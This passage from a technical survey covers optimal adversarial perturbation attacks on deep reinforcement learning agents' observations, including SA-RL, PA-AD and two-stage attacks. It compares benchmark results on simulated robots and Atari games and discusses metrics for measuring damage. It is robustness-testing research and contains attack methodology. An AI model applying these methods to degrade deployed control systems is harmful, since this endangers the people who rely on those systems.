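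2. The program clips s + Δ so that it stays within the budget, and shows the victim the result.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
4. The attacker stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the attacker's network to favour perturbations that led to high attacker returns.

The attack is black-box in the sense that the attacker treats the victim as part of the environment and so doesn't need its parameters or gradients. But the attacker does need to see the true state and the reward at every step, and to practise for a long time. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers on simulated walking and running bodies for 2 million steps on the simpler bodies and 5 million on a four-legged one. Wang's objection that attackers generally can't practise in the victim's training environment applies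 here. Developers testing their own policies have all of this access, so the method suits testing better than real attacks.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already formulated the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process of this kind. They solve it by value or policy iteration if the attacker knows the victim, the dynamics and the rewards, and by reinforcement learning if not. Their version is also more general, because the attacker's reward can be any function of the true state and the victim's action. For example, it could reward guiding the agent to chosen states or making a controller waste energy. They call minimising the victim's reward the most natural objective, but the construction works equally well for the others. The existence of an optimal return-minimising attack is therefore no argument for choosing return as the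 target, since an optimal energy-wasting attack exists for the same reason.

For a victim that always takes the action π(s̃) when it observes s̃, Russo and Proutiere derive a useful identity. Let $Q^{\chi}(s,\tilde{s})$ be the attacker's expected return from showing s̃ in state s and following its attack χ afterwards, and let $Q^{\pi\circ\chi}$ be the action value of the victim under that attack. Then

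$$Q^{\chi}(s,\tilde{s})=-Q^{\pi\circ\chi}(s,\pi(\tilde{s}))$$

Two observations that trigger the same action from the victim therefore have the same value to the attacker. If the attacker can see the victim's actions, it can estimate a value for each action instead of for every possible observation.

This saving matters because the merged process has as many actions as there are allowed observations. An Atari frame reduced to 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and many victims take four frames as input. Against such a victim, an SA-RL attacker has to output a change to each of 28,224 numbers at every step, even though the victim chooses among at most 18 actions.

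Russo and Proutiere deal with large spaces in two ways. They train the attacker with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that outputs one perturbation instead of a probability for each. A fixed last layer scales any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. They also describe the state by a few features. In Pong, four numbers give the position of the ball and the heights of the two paddles, and the attacker may shift one of these numbers by one pixel. This makes the search very small, but someone who knows the game must choose the features. The attack is also optimal only among shifts of this kind, and some other change to the image might do more damage.

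### Searching over actions instead of images

Sun and colleagues reduce the search without any hand-made features. Their attack, PA-AD, starts from the observation that an attacker who shows ν(s) in state s has in effect replaced the victim's policy with another one. The policies it can produce within the budget form the set

$$\Pi_{\varepsilon}=\left\{\pi_{\nu}:\ \pi_{\nu}(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s)),\ \nu(s)\in B_{\varepsilon}(s)\ \text{for every } s\right\}$$

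Suppose, for example, that a victim can go left or right and goes left with probability 0.8, and that the allowed observations can move this probability anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. There may be billions of such observations, but the attacker is in effect choosing one number in that interval.

Sun and colleagues' main theorem is that at least one optimal attack lies on the outermost boundary of the set. This boundary consists of the reachable policies that the attacker can't push any further from the original policy in the same direction, in any state. In the example, the boundary is the two ends of the interval, so the attacker can ignore everything between 0.5 and 0.9.

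The proof relies on a lemma by Dadashi and colleagues about policies that differ in a single state, and the idea behind it is fairly simple. Shift the victim's probabilities in one state s by an amount x in a fixed direction, and leave all other states alone. The value of s consists of the reward collected before the agent next returns to s, plus the value of s again, discounted for the time that the return took. The first part and the discount are both linear in x, because x has no influence on what happens elsewhere. So for some constants a, b, c and d,

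$$V(s)=(a+bx)+(c+dx)\,V(s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V(s)=\frac{a+bx}{1-c-dx}$$

The slope of this fraction never changes sign, so as x grows, the value only falls, only rises or stays constant, and the values of the other states never move the opposite way. If an optimal attack goes only part of the way in some direction, going further can't raise the victim's value, because otherwise removing the perturbation in s would lower it and the attack wouldn't be optimal. Going all the way is therefore at least as good for the attacker.

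The theorem says how far to push but not in which direction. PA-AD divides the work accordingly. A component called the director learns the direction by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. A second component, the actor, doesn't learn at all. It searches for the allowed observation that pushes the victim as far as possible in the direction the director chose:

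$$\max_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s)}\left\|\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right\|\quad\text{with } \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{parallel to the direction}$$

Against a deterministic victim, the director chooses an action. The actor then searches for the observation that puts this action furthest ahead of the next-best one, much as an attack on an image classifier might aim for a chosen wrong label. If the actions are continuous, the director chooses a target, such as a set of motor forces, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to that target as possible.

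Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director together with an exact actor produces an optimal attack. In an 18-action game with a deterministic victim, the director picks one of 18 options at each step, while an SA-RL attacker must choose 28,224 numbers. The director has the smaller task only when the state is larger than the action space, as it is in most games with images. Unlike SA-RL, however, this attack needs the victim's network, which the actor uses to search for observations.

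### What makes an attack optimal on paper

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every solution of its objective is an optimal attack, for every environment, every victim and every budget. SA-RL and PA-AD both qualify. The one-step attacks don't, because they can miss the optimal attack both when the attacker can force any switch of action, as in the two-state problem, and when the attacker can only shift probabilities, as with the victim that goes left with probability 0.8.

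Suppose this victim now faces two decisions, with γ = 1. At the first, going right ends the episode with a reward of 6, and going left leads to the second decision. There, left earns 10 and right earns 0. Without an attack, the victim goes left with probability 0.8 at each decision, so its expected return is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the second decision and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 overall. The attacker can again set the probability of going left anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, separately at each decision.

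| Probability of left, first decision | Probability of left, second decision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no attack) | 0.8 (no attack) | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

At the first decision, left has an action value of 8 and right has a value of 6, so the misclassification, worst-action and lowest-expected-value objectives all make left less likely. The maximal action difference attacker also chooses 0.5, because it is further from 0.8 than 0.9 is. All four one-step attackers therefore reduce the return to 5.5. The strongest attack instead makes left more likely, because the second decision, once attacked, is worth only 5. Both attacks lie on the outermost boundary, but at opposite ends. Sun and colleagues use the same structure in their proof for the misclassification objective. Their printed inequalities seem to contain slips, which the numbers here avoid.

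An objective can also fail the definition when no planning is involved. Suppose a victim chooses once among three actions that earn 10, 4 and 0, and the attacker can move a tenth of the probability between actions. The worst-action objective moves that tenth to the third action but doesn't specify which action to take it from. Taking it from the first lowers the return by 1, and taking it from the second lowers it by 0.4. Both count as perfect solutions, so the objective fails the definition, although a small tie-breaking rule would fix it.

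In a small enough environment, it is possible to calculate how far a one-step attack falls short of the optimal attack. Russo and Proutiere did so on a six-by-six grid with exits in two corners and a reward of −1 per step. The optimal attack prevents the agent from ever reaching an exit when it starts in 27 of the 34 other cells. Their version of the worst-action attack does this for 26 cells, and their version of the misclassification attack for 10. In this grid, at least, an attacker who knows the victim's action values can do nearly as well as the optimal attack without any planning.

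### Training a bad policy first

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem differently. In the first stage the attacker forgets about the victim and the budget. It trains a policy of its own with the reward reversed, so that this "deceptive" policy π⁻ collects as little reward as possible. In the second stage the attacker makes the victim imitate it. At each step, projected gradient descent looks for the allowed observation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to those of the deceptive policy:

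$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\min_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\,\|\,\pi^{-}(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)$$

The attacker does all the planning in the first stage, choosing among game moves instead of images. For Atari games, Qiaoben and colleagues trained the deceptive policies for 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims. Since the first stage doesn't involve the victim, an attacker could use the same deceptive policy against several victims.

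In arguing for their method, Qiaoben and colleagues call it pessimistic for an attacker to rely on the victim's own action values, because those values ignore all later attacks. Their method instead assumes, optimistically, that the victim will go on to perform about as badly as the deceptive policy.

The optimism is justified if the budget lets the attacker force any action in any state. The victim then does exactly what the deceptive policy would do, and no attack can lower the return further. With a smaller budget, the deceptive policy may rely on an action that the attacker can't trigger. In the two-state problem of the previous section, the deceptive policy takes action E to reach "fall". If no allowed observation makes the victim fall, it collects at least 7.7 on that route, whereas switching it to D would have left it with 2. PA-AD avoids this mistake because its director trains with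 the real victim and learns which directions don't help lower the return.

Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack is stronger than any given rival under certain conditions, mainly that the victim's probability for each action, divided by the deceptive policy's, stays close enough to 1 in every state. If the deceptive policy never takes some action that the victim still takes occasionally, that ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The guarantee therefore holds when the victim imitates the deceptive policy closely, but it doesn't establish what happens when the perturbation budget is tight.

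### What each attack needs, and what neural networks cost it

All of these attackers read the true state before the victim receives its observation. Their other requirements differ.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Access to the environment | Optimal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Action probabilities in every state | All transition probabilities and rewards | The sweeps converge |
| Russo and Proutiere, black-box | Permission to run it | States and rewards during practice | Learning finds the best attack |
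| SA-RL | Permission to run it | States and rewards during practice | Learning finds the best attack |
| PA-AD | The network and its gradients | States and rewards during practice | Director and actor both succeed fully |
| Two-stage | The network and its gradients | States and rewards to train the deceptive policy | The budget allows perfect imitation |

The last column describes ideal conditions, and deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee any of them. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when a neural network represents the attacker. Training may produce a mediocre attack because it never explored a better one, just as it may produce a mediocre strategy for an ordinary agent.

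How much a trained attacker lowers the return depends heavily on tuning. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with 216 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, against one simulated walker. Only one combination brought the average reward into the range from 1,000 to 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, about the same as without an attack. PA-AD was less sensitive to tuning, but only about a fifth of the settings brought the reward below 2,000. For their main comparison on simulated bodies like this one, they trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the strongest.

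The actor is a further source of error in PA-AD. The theorem assumes that the actor finds the best observation, but the standard implementation takes a single gradient step. If the victim's policy is stochastic, the implementation also drops the requirement that the change be exactly parallel to the director's choice. Instead, it rewards the actor separately for a large change and for a small angle between that change and the director's choice. Sun and colleagues argue that these shortcuts do less harm than having to explore a large space of perturbations, and their comparisons with SA-RL support this. Outside Pong, Russo and Proutiere train each attack at a budget of 0.05 and reuse it at other budgets by changing only the scaling layer, so they do not search for the best attack at those other budgets.

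Because of these errors, a trained attacker shows only that some attack achieves a given expected discounted return, and the true minimum may be much lower. An exact solution gives that minimum, so no attack within the budget can push the return below it. The gap can be large in Mountain Car, where the lowest possible score is known to be −200. Against the same victim and with the same number of training steps, SA-RL lowered the score to −128 and PA-AD lowered it to −199.45. A developer who had tested that victim only with SA-RL would have taken −128 as its worst case.

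## Do attacks aimed at return lower it most in tests?

In most tests on undefended policies they do, but much depends on how well the attacker searches. Return-minimising attacks sometimes lose, even to attacks that only try to change the victim's next action. (The scores below leave out the discount, so a very narrow loss could also come from that mismatch.)

### Four simulated bodies

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The victims were undefended PPO policies that observe between 11 and 111 numbers. Sun and colleagues later attacked the same victims with PA-AD. These are average rewards over 50 episodes:

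| Body | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On all four bodies, SA-RL and PA-AD, which train on the victim's negated reward, lowered the score more than the other attacks did. Robust Sarsa came third each time.

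Robust Sarsa, which triggers the action with the lowest estimated value, is a one-step attack, but it does take long-run return into account. Sarsa is an old method for estimating a policy's action values, named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Zhang and colleagues first record the victim at work and then train a network Q to minimise

$$\sum_t\left(r_t+\gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\right)^2+\lambda L_{\mathrm{robust}}$$

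The sum makes each action's value agree with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. This is enough to estimate the value of actions the victim takes. But the attacker also needs the values of actions the victim would not normally take, and the network's estimates for those are partly guesses. The term L_robust penalizes sudden jumps in the estimate, which keeps a slightly changed action from getting an absurd value. Training starts by allowing no change to the action and gradually allows larger changes.

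Robust Sarsa can't plan a sequence of perturbations, but switching to it from maximal action difference lowered the reward more on every simulated robot than switching from Robust Sarsa to SA-RL did. The first switch lowered the reward by 1,533 points on Walker2d and the second by 250. On HalfCheetah, the reductions were 1,347 and 1,149. Much of the advantage of attacks aimed at return therefore came from a good estimate of which actions lower it, without any planning.

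Planning seems to matter most for pushing scores below zero. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which Robust Sarsa made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, which still earns a small positive reward, while SA-RL made them move backwards. An attacker can probably topple a body with a few well-chosen errors, but it has to leave the body able to move if it wants to keep it going the wrong way.

An attack aimed at lowering value needs a good estimate of value. Zhang and colleagues also ran a critic-based attack modelled on the one by Pattanaik and colleagues. It left Walker2d with a return of 3,424 and HalfCheetah with 5,761, and it did less damage than random noise on both.

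### Atari games

The results look quite different when the victim observes images. Sun and colleagues attacked thirteen undefended Atari players, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C, a method that learns action probabilities directly. They averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. These are the DQN results:

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Misclassification | Worst action | Maximal action difference | SA-RL | PA-AD |
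|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
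| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD gave the lowest score against all thirteen victims. SA-RL also aims to lower return, but its scores were always within 10% of those under random noise, and the misclassification attack lowered scores more than SA-RL did against every victim.

On Boxing, SA-RL left the victim with a score of 94 despite having the theoretically right objective, while the misclassification attack left it with 53 despite having the wrong one. The difference lies in how the attacks search for perturbations. Misclassification isn't the better objective, since PA-AD has the same objective as SA-RL and left a score of 19. The misclassification attack uses the victim's gradients to compute which way to change each pixel. SA-RL has to find this by trial and error over tens of thousands of pixel values, and against a deterministic victim, a perturbation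 that doesn't change the action gives it no learning signal. SA-RL and PA-AD were trained for the same number of frames, 5 million against DQN and 10 million against A2C. More training might have helped SA-RL, but these scores don't show how much more it would need.

The results for the one-step attacks are also unexpected. The worst-action attack beat the misclassification attack on RoadRunner but lost to it in the other six games. In Wang's tests on undefended Atari agents, the worst-action attack did better in all three games. Wang's budget was 16 to 78 times larger than the budgets in the table. This probably explains most of the disagreement, because an attack with a small budget often can't make the agent take the worst action.

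The RoadRunner result also varied widely across episodes. The standard deviation was 12,331, more than twice the average, so the agent probably failed almost completely in most episodes and did quite well in a few.

### The objective and the search

An attack's score depends on both its objective and how well it searches. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL's average score was −660 and PA-AD's was −356. With 50 episodes, the standard error of each average is about a seventh of the standard deviation across episodes, or roughly 31 points for SA-RL and 43 for PA-AD, so the gap of 304 points is too large to be due to chance. Both attacks would find the same minimum if they searched perfectly, so PA-AD must have missed it here, and SA-RL may have too.

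The size of the search explains part of the pattern. PA-AD searches over the victim's actions and SA-RL over its observations. On Ant, PA-AD searches over 8 numbers instead of 111, and it won by 1,708 points. On HalfCheetah, it searches over 6 instead of 17, so it has less to gain, and the losses from its approximate actor may outweigh the benefit of a smaller search. But PA-AD won on Walker2d, which has the same dimensions as HalfCheetah, so size can't be the whole explanation.

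PA-AD also starts training with an advantage. Sun and colleagues note that its actor pushes the victim's policy as far as possible from the first training step, so an untrained PA-AD attacker already behaves much like maximal action difference. An untrained SA-RL attacker behaves like random noise. The most successful return-minimising attack therefore begins as an attack on actions and then learns which changes of action lower return most. This makes it hard to treat its success as evidence that attacks aimed at return work better than attacks aimed at actions.

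A cleaner test of the objective would train two SA-RL attackers with the same network, settings and number of steps, rewarding one for lowering the victim's reward and the other for changing the victim's actions. Any difference in the victim's return would then come from the objective.

### Unequal attackers, shared victims

The attacks in these tables have different kinds of access to the victim. Of the trained attacks, only SA-RL does not use the victim's network. PA-AD therefore beats SA-RL partly because it has better access, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. SA-RL's lead over Robust Sarsa is more impressive because SA-RL lacks access to the network, although it trains against the victim while Robust Sarsa learns only from recordings.

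The attacks also differ in how much training they use. For each body, the Robust Sarsa score is the lowest from 30 trained value networks, the PA-AD score the lowest from 50 trained attackers, and the SA-RL score the lowest from roughly 100 to 200. Maximal action difference needs no training. Sun and colleagues report that training one PA-AD attacker on Ant takes 3.76 hours on a graphics processor, so training 50 would take 188 hours.

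Taking the lowest score makes sense for a developer who wants to know how badly a policy can fail. It is less fair for comparing methods, because a method with more attempts has more chances to find good settings and to get lucky. If 150 SA-RL attackers on Walker2d were all equally good, and the same 50 episodes were used both to select the best and to score it, the lowest average would typically be about 190 points too low. Robust Sarsa would gain about as much from luck, since it had fewer attempts but more variable scores. Maximal action difference would gain nothing from luck, but it leaves return 1,783 points higher than SA-RL does there, which is too large a gap for luck to explain.

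The Atari comparison is uneven because Sun and colleagues gave the misclassification attack one gradient step and the worst-action and maximal-action-difference attacks ten. They also ran a ten-step version of the misclassification attack with momentum, which carries some of each step's direction into the next. On Seaquest, this version lowered the DQN agent's score to 2,337, nearly the same as PA-AD's 2,304. On Pong, it lowered the A2C agent's score to −11, compared with −13 for PA-AD. On RoadRunner and Alien, though, PA-AD still lowered scores much more than this stronger version did.

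The budgets vary from game to game, so they could have been chosen to favour one attack. To check this, Sun and colleagues tried other budgets in three games for each training method, and PA-AD still did better than the other attacks. Eleven of the thirteen budgets are also smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values of an 8-bit pixel, so rounding the perturbed image back to 8 bits would erase the attack. With these budgets, an attacker must in practice be able to alter the numbers after the image has been converted for the network.

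The table of simulated bodies contains only four victims, one per body. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each body, attacked them all with four simpler attacks, and kept the one with median robustness, which guards against an atypical victim. The figures for random noise, maximal action difference, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL are identical in the two papers, so the later paper adds results for PA-AD but doesn't independently confirm the rest.

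They also attacked undefended agents with a memory. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa lowered return to 1,259 and SA-RL to 1,523, but the spreads were around 900 points, so the difference could be chance. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL clearly lowered return more, to −886 compared with 2,899 for Robust Sarsa.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests undefended policies more broadly. It uses the same four bodies, but with one victim trained by PPO and another by SAC, a method that learns action values and reuses old experience. It also trains each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker once with PPO and once with SAC. Scores are averages over 20 episodes, and the "best one-step" column gives the lowest score among maximal action difference, a gradient attack on the victim's value estimate, and Robust Sarsa.

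| Victim | No attack | Best one-step | SA-RL (PPO) | SA-RL (SAC) | PA-AD (PPO) | PA-AD (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 3,447 | −61 | −128 | −21 | −65 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 3,288 | 936 | −51 | 1,171 | 1,757 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 | 1,360 | 871 | 2,828 | 1,460 | 2,683 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,194 | 3,034 | 2,979 | 3,070 | 3,166 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,895 | 2,140 | 1,961 | 540 | 2,098 | 624 |
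| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 | 2,732 | 1,911 | 2,143 | 3,252 | 337 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,628 | 1,975 | 511 | 588 | 143 | −404 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | −106 | −725 | −1,953 | −7 | −1,047 |

A return-minimising attack produced the lowest score for each of the eight victims, which is the best evidence so far that the earlier result wasn't peculiar to four policies. But the lowest score came from SA-RL for six victims and PA-AD for two, and never from the PPO-trained version of PA-AD, which had done so well against the earlier victims.

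The algorithm used to train the attacker can matter more than the choice between SA-RL and PA-AD. Against the PPO Hopper, SA-RL lowered the score to 871 when trained with PPO, but only to 2,828 when trained with SAC. Against the PPO Walker2d, SAC worked much better than PPO. Of the 32 scores for trained attackers, 5 are higher than the score under the best one-step attack on the same victim, and 3 of those 5 come from the PPO Hopper. A tester who trained only SAC attackers would have rated that Hopper as nearly robust, although Robust Sarsa could more than halve its reward.

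The same attack can also affect individual victims very differently. Maximal action difference lowered the reward of undefended PPO policies for the same walker body by 3% in the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, by 36% in their 2021 table, and not at all here. A ranking of attacks based on a single walker policy is therefore not very reliable unless the gaps are very large.

The RoAd-RL benchmark is broad but doesn't test the claim about return. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes with DQN, PPO and SAC agents in a lunar landing task and a highway driving task. They used three attacks: FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential inputs. All three follow gradients to increase the policy's loss, and none minimises return or plans ahead.

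Mohan and colleagues scored each attack by the average return across five budgets, including zero, relative to the return without an attack. Without defences, FGSM reduced the DQN lander's score to 0.793 and PGD reduced it to 0.848. PGD takes ten steps and normally finds a higher loss than FGSM. If it did so here, it caused less damage because it was maximising the wrong quantity. The order reversed for the SAC lander, which scored 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. The PPO lander scored above 1 under every attack, but it performed poorly even without one, and they warn against reading this as robustness.

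In the highway environment, no attack lowered any undefended agent's score by more than about 3%, and Mohan and colleagues describe the environment as largely robust to attack. That conclusion holds for the three attacks they ran, but a different attack might do more damage. Although the Boxing agent kept 95 of its 96 points under maximal action difference, PA-AD reduced its score to 19 with the same budget.

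Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the largest recent search for strong attackers in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. For each of 24 agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, they trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers, and ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes. One such sweep takes about 1,382 hours of processor time. All the agents had been trained to resist perturbations, so the results don't apply directly to undefended policies.

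Robust Sarsa gave the lowest score against 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL against 8 and PA-AD against 3. Robust Sarsa led even though it had the fewest attempts and Andam and colleagues had already used 40 Robust Sarsa attackers to weed out weak agents. However, the scores they report are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes, while SA-RL and PA-AD train to lower the average over all episodes. An attack that causes a disaster in one episode out of five therefore has little effect on the reported score.

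The margins are more informative than the number of wins. When Robust Sarsa won, it usually beat the better of the other two attacks by less than 75 points, and never by more than 249. It sometimes lost by much more: one Walker2d agent scored 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and 1,603 under PA-AD, and another scored 4,858 under Robust Sarsa and 3,866 under SA-RL. A tester who ran only Robust Sarsa would have overrated 11 of the 24 agents, one of them by more than 1,000 points, while running only SA-RL and PA-AD would have overrated 13, none by more than 249.

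## How is damage compared across environments?

A margin of 75 points is small on Walker2d, where an unattacked agent can score more than 4,000, and impossible in Pong, where scores run only from −21 to 21. Ranking attacks over many tasks, or saying that one task is more fragile than another, therefore requires a common scale. Several exist, and the choice of scale sometimes changes which attack ranks as stronger.

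### Raw scores, percentages and floors

The simplest measure is raw return, the average episode score under attack. It works well for comparing attacks on one victim in one game, but averaging it over games gives most of the weight to the games with the highest scores. In Sun and colleagues' Atari table, the RoadRunner agent accounts for 79% of the total unattacked score of the seven DQN agents. The average score over the seven games is 1,911 under the worst-action attack and 3,105 under the misclassification attack. By this measure the worst-action attack looks stronger, although it did less damage in six of the seven games.

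A percentage drop removes the difference in size. If $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the average score without an attack and $S_{\text{adv}}$ the average score under attack, it is

$$100\times\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{adv}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

On this scale the order reverses, with an average drop of 74% for misclassification and 47% for worst action.

But percentage drops depend on where a game's scoring scale has its zero. The misclassification attack lowered the Pong score from 21 to −10, a drop of 148%, even though the agent could have lost another 11 points. If the game added 21 to every score, the same play would give a drop of 74%. The formula also fails when the original score is negative. An attack that lowers a Mountain Car score from −100 to −200 has a "drop" of −100%, which would wrongly imply that the score improved.

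Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, avoids this by dividing by the distance to the lowest score that the game allows, $S_{\min}$:

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{adv}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\min}}$$

This normalised impact is 0 if the attack does nothing and 1 if the agent does as badly as possible. Adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. One attack in Korkmaz's experiments left the agent with 1,168 points in Riverraid and 285 in JamesBond, but its impact was 0.93 in Riverraid and 0.45 in JamesBond, because the Riverraid agent had far more points to lose.

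The table applies the three measures to PA-AD's results.

| Task | No attack | PA-AD | Points lost | Percentage drop | Normalised impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 42 | 200% | 1.00 |
| Freeway | 34 | 9 | 25 | 74% | 0.74 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 0 | 46,278 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 3,007 | 95% | no fixed minimum |
| Ant | 5,687 | −2,580 | 8,267 | 145% | no fixed minimum |

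RoadRunner loses the most points, Pong loses the largest percentage of its score, and normalised impact rates the two as equal. A Hopper episode ends when the body falls over, so an attacker has little time to push the score below zero, whereas an Ant that walks backwards can keep losing reward for a long time. Ant's 145% drop therefore doesn't mean that its policy is more fragile than Hopper's.

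A different problem arises in Pong, where the attacked agent already gets the lowest possible score, −21, so a stronger attack would not lower it. Korkmaz tested seven kinds of perturbation in Pong, and all of them had an impact between 0.96 and 1, so it is hard to tell from these results which is strongest. One alternative is to measure the smallest perturbation that does a given amount of damage. Schott and colleagues describe the same choice for attacks on neural networks in general, where the attacker either looks for the nearest input that changes the output or limits the size of the perturbation and looks for the largest change in output within that limit.

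### Comparison with random play

The lowest possible score isn't always a sensible reference point. Suppose a trained agent scores 10,000, random play scores 4,000, and an attack brings the agent down to 4,000. If the minimum is 0, the impact is only 0.6, although the attack has wiped out everything the agent learned. Measuring the distance from a random policy's score, $S_{\text{rand}}$, makes this visible:

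$$\frac{S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{rand}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here 1 means no damage, 0 means the victim does only as well as chance, and a negative number means it does worse than chance. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state ring example, the victim gets 100 without an attack and 0 under the best attack, while choosing at random gets 50. The measure is therefore −1, and the victim would do better to ignore its observations and choose at random.

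This scale becomes unstable if the victim was barely better than random to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dividing by a low clean score causes similar trouble, as in the ratio that Mohan and colleagues use, which is based on the area under a curve of return against budget. With budgets up to 0.05, it is roughly

$$\frac{\int_0^{0.05}S_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{0.05\,S_{\text{clean}}}$$

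Their weak PPO lunar lander had a ratio of −11.7 under attack with an added defence that tries to detect false observations, compared with about −2 for the much better DQN lander. Some of that gap probably comes from dividing by a small number. The area also depends on an implicit choice about budgets, since budgets from 0.025 to 0.05 make up half the range and so strongly influence the result.

### Changed actions and failed tasks

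Other measures leave the score out. The share of actions changed over an episode of T steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left[\pi(\tilde{s}_t)\neq\pi(s_t)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the false observation changes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The share always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to compare across games, but it is a poor guide to damage, as the PGD attack in Venkatesh and colleagues' continuous grid showed. For motor forces the share is almost useless, because nearly any perturbation changes them slightly.

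A failure rate is the share of episodes in which the agent doesn't complete its task, and a win rate is the share of games it wins. An attack can greatly reduce return without changing these rates, or change them greatly with little effect on return. A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. An attack that turns 21–0 wins into 21–19 wins lowers the score by 19 points per game but leaves the win rate at 100%. An attack that turns 21–20 wins into 20–21 losses lowers the score by only two points per game, but the win rate falls from 100% to 0%. Which attack is worse depends on whether the margin matters. Neither rate measures harm that the agent does while completing its task, so measuring that harm requires a separate cost signal.

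### One number for many attacks

Developers usually try several attacks on a policy. If attack k leaves a score of $S^{(k)}$, they can report the lowest:

$$S_{\text{worst}}=\min_k S^{(k)}$$

Zhang and colleagues rate agents this way in their 2021 paper, using six types of attack and hundreds of trained attackers per agent. The alternative is an average over attacks, which Sun and colleagues also report. The two can rank agents differently, as they do for two Walker2d agents trained to resist perturbations:

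| Agent | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,259 | 1,042 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,178 | 1,224 |

SA-PPO has the better average and ATLA-PPO the better minimum. But SA-PPO leads on average only because random noise counts as an attack. Without that column the averages are 2,857 and 2,991, and ATLA-PPO leads on both measures. (Its lead in the minimum is small compared with the variation between episodes, so it could be chance.)

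The lowest score fits the idea of a worst case better, since a real attacker would pick the best attack available rather than a random one from a list. However, it can only fall as testers add attacks. SA-PPO's lowest score on Walker2d was 2,908 before PA-AD existed, and the same agent's lowest score is now 1,042. Lowest scores from two papers are comparable only if the papers ran much the same attacks with similar effort.

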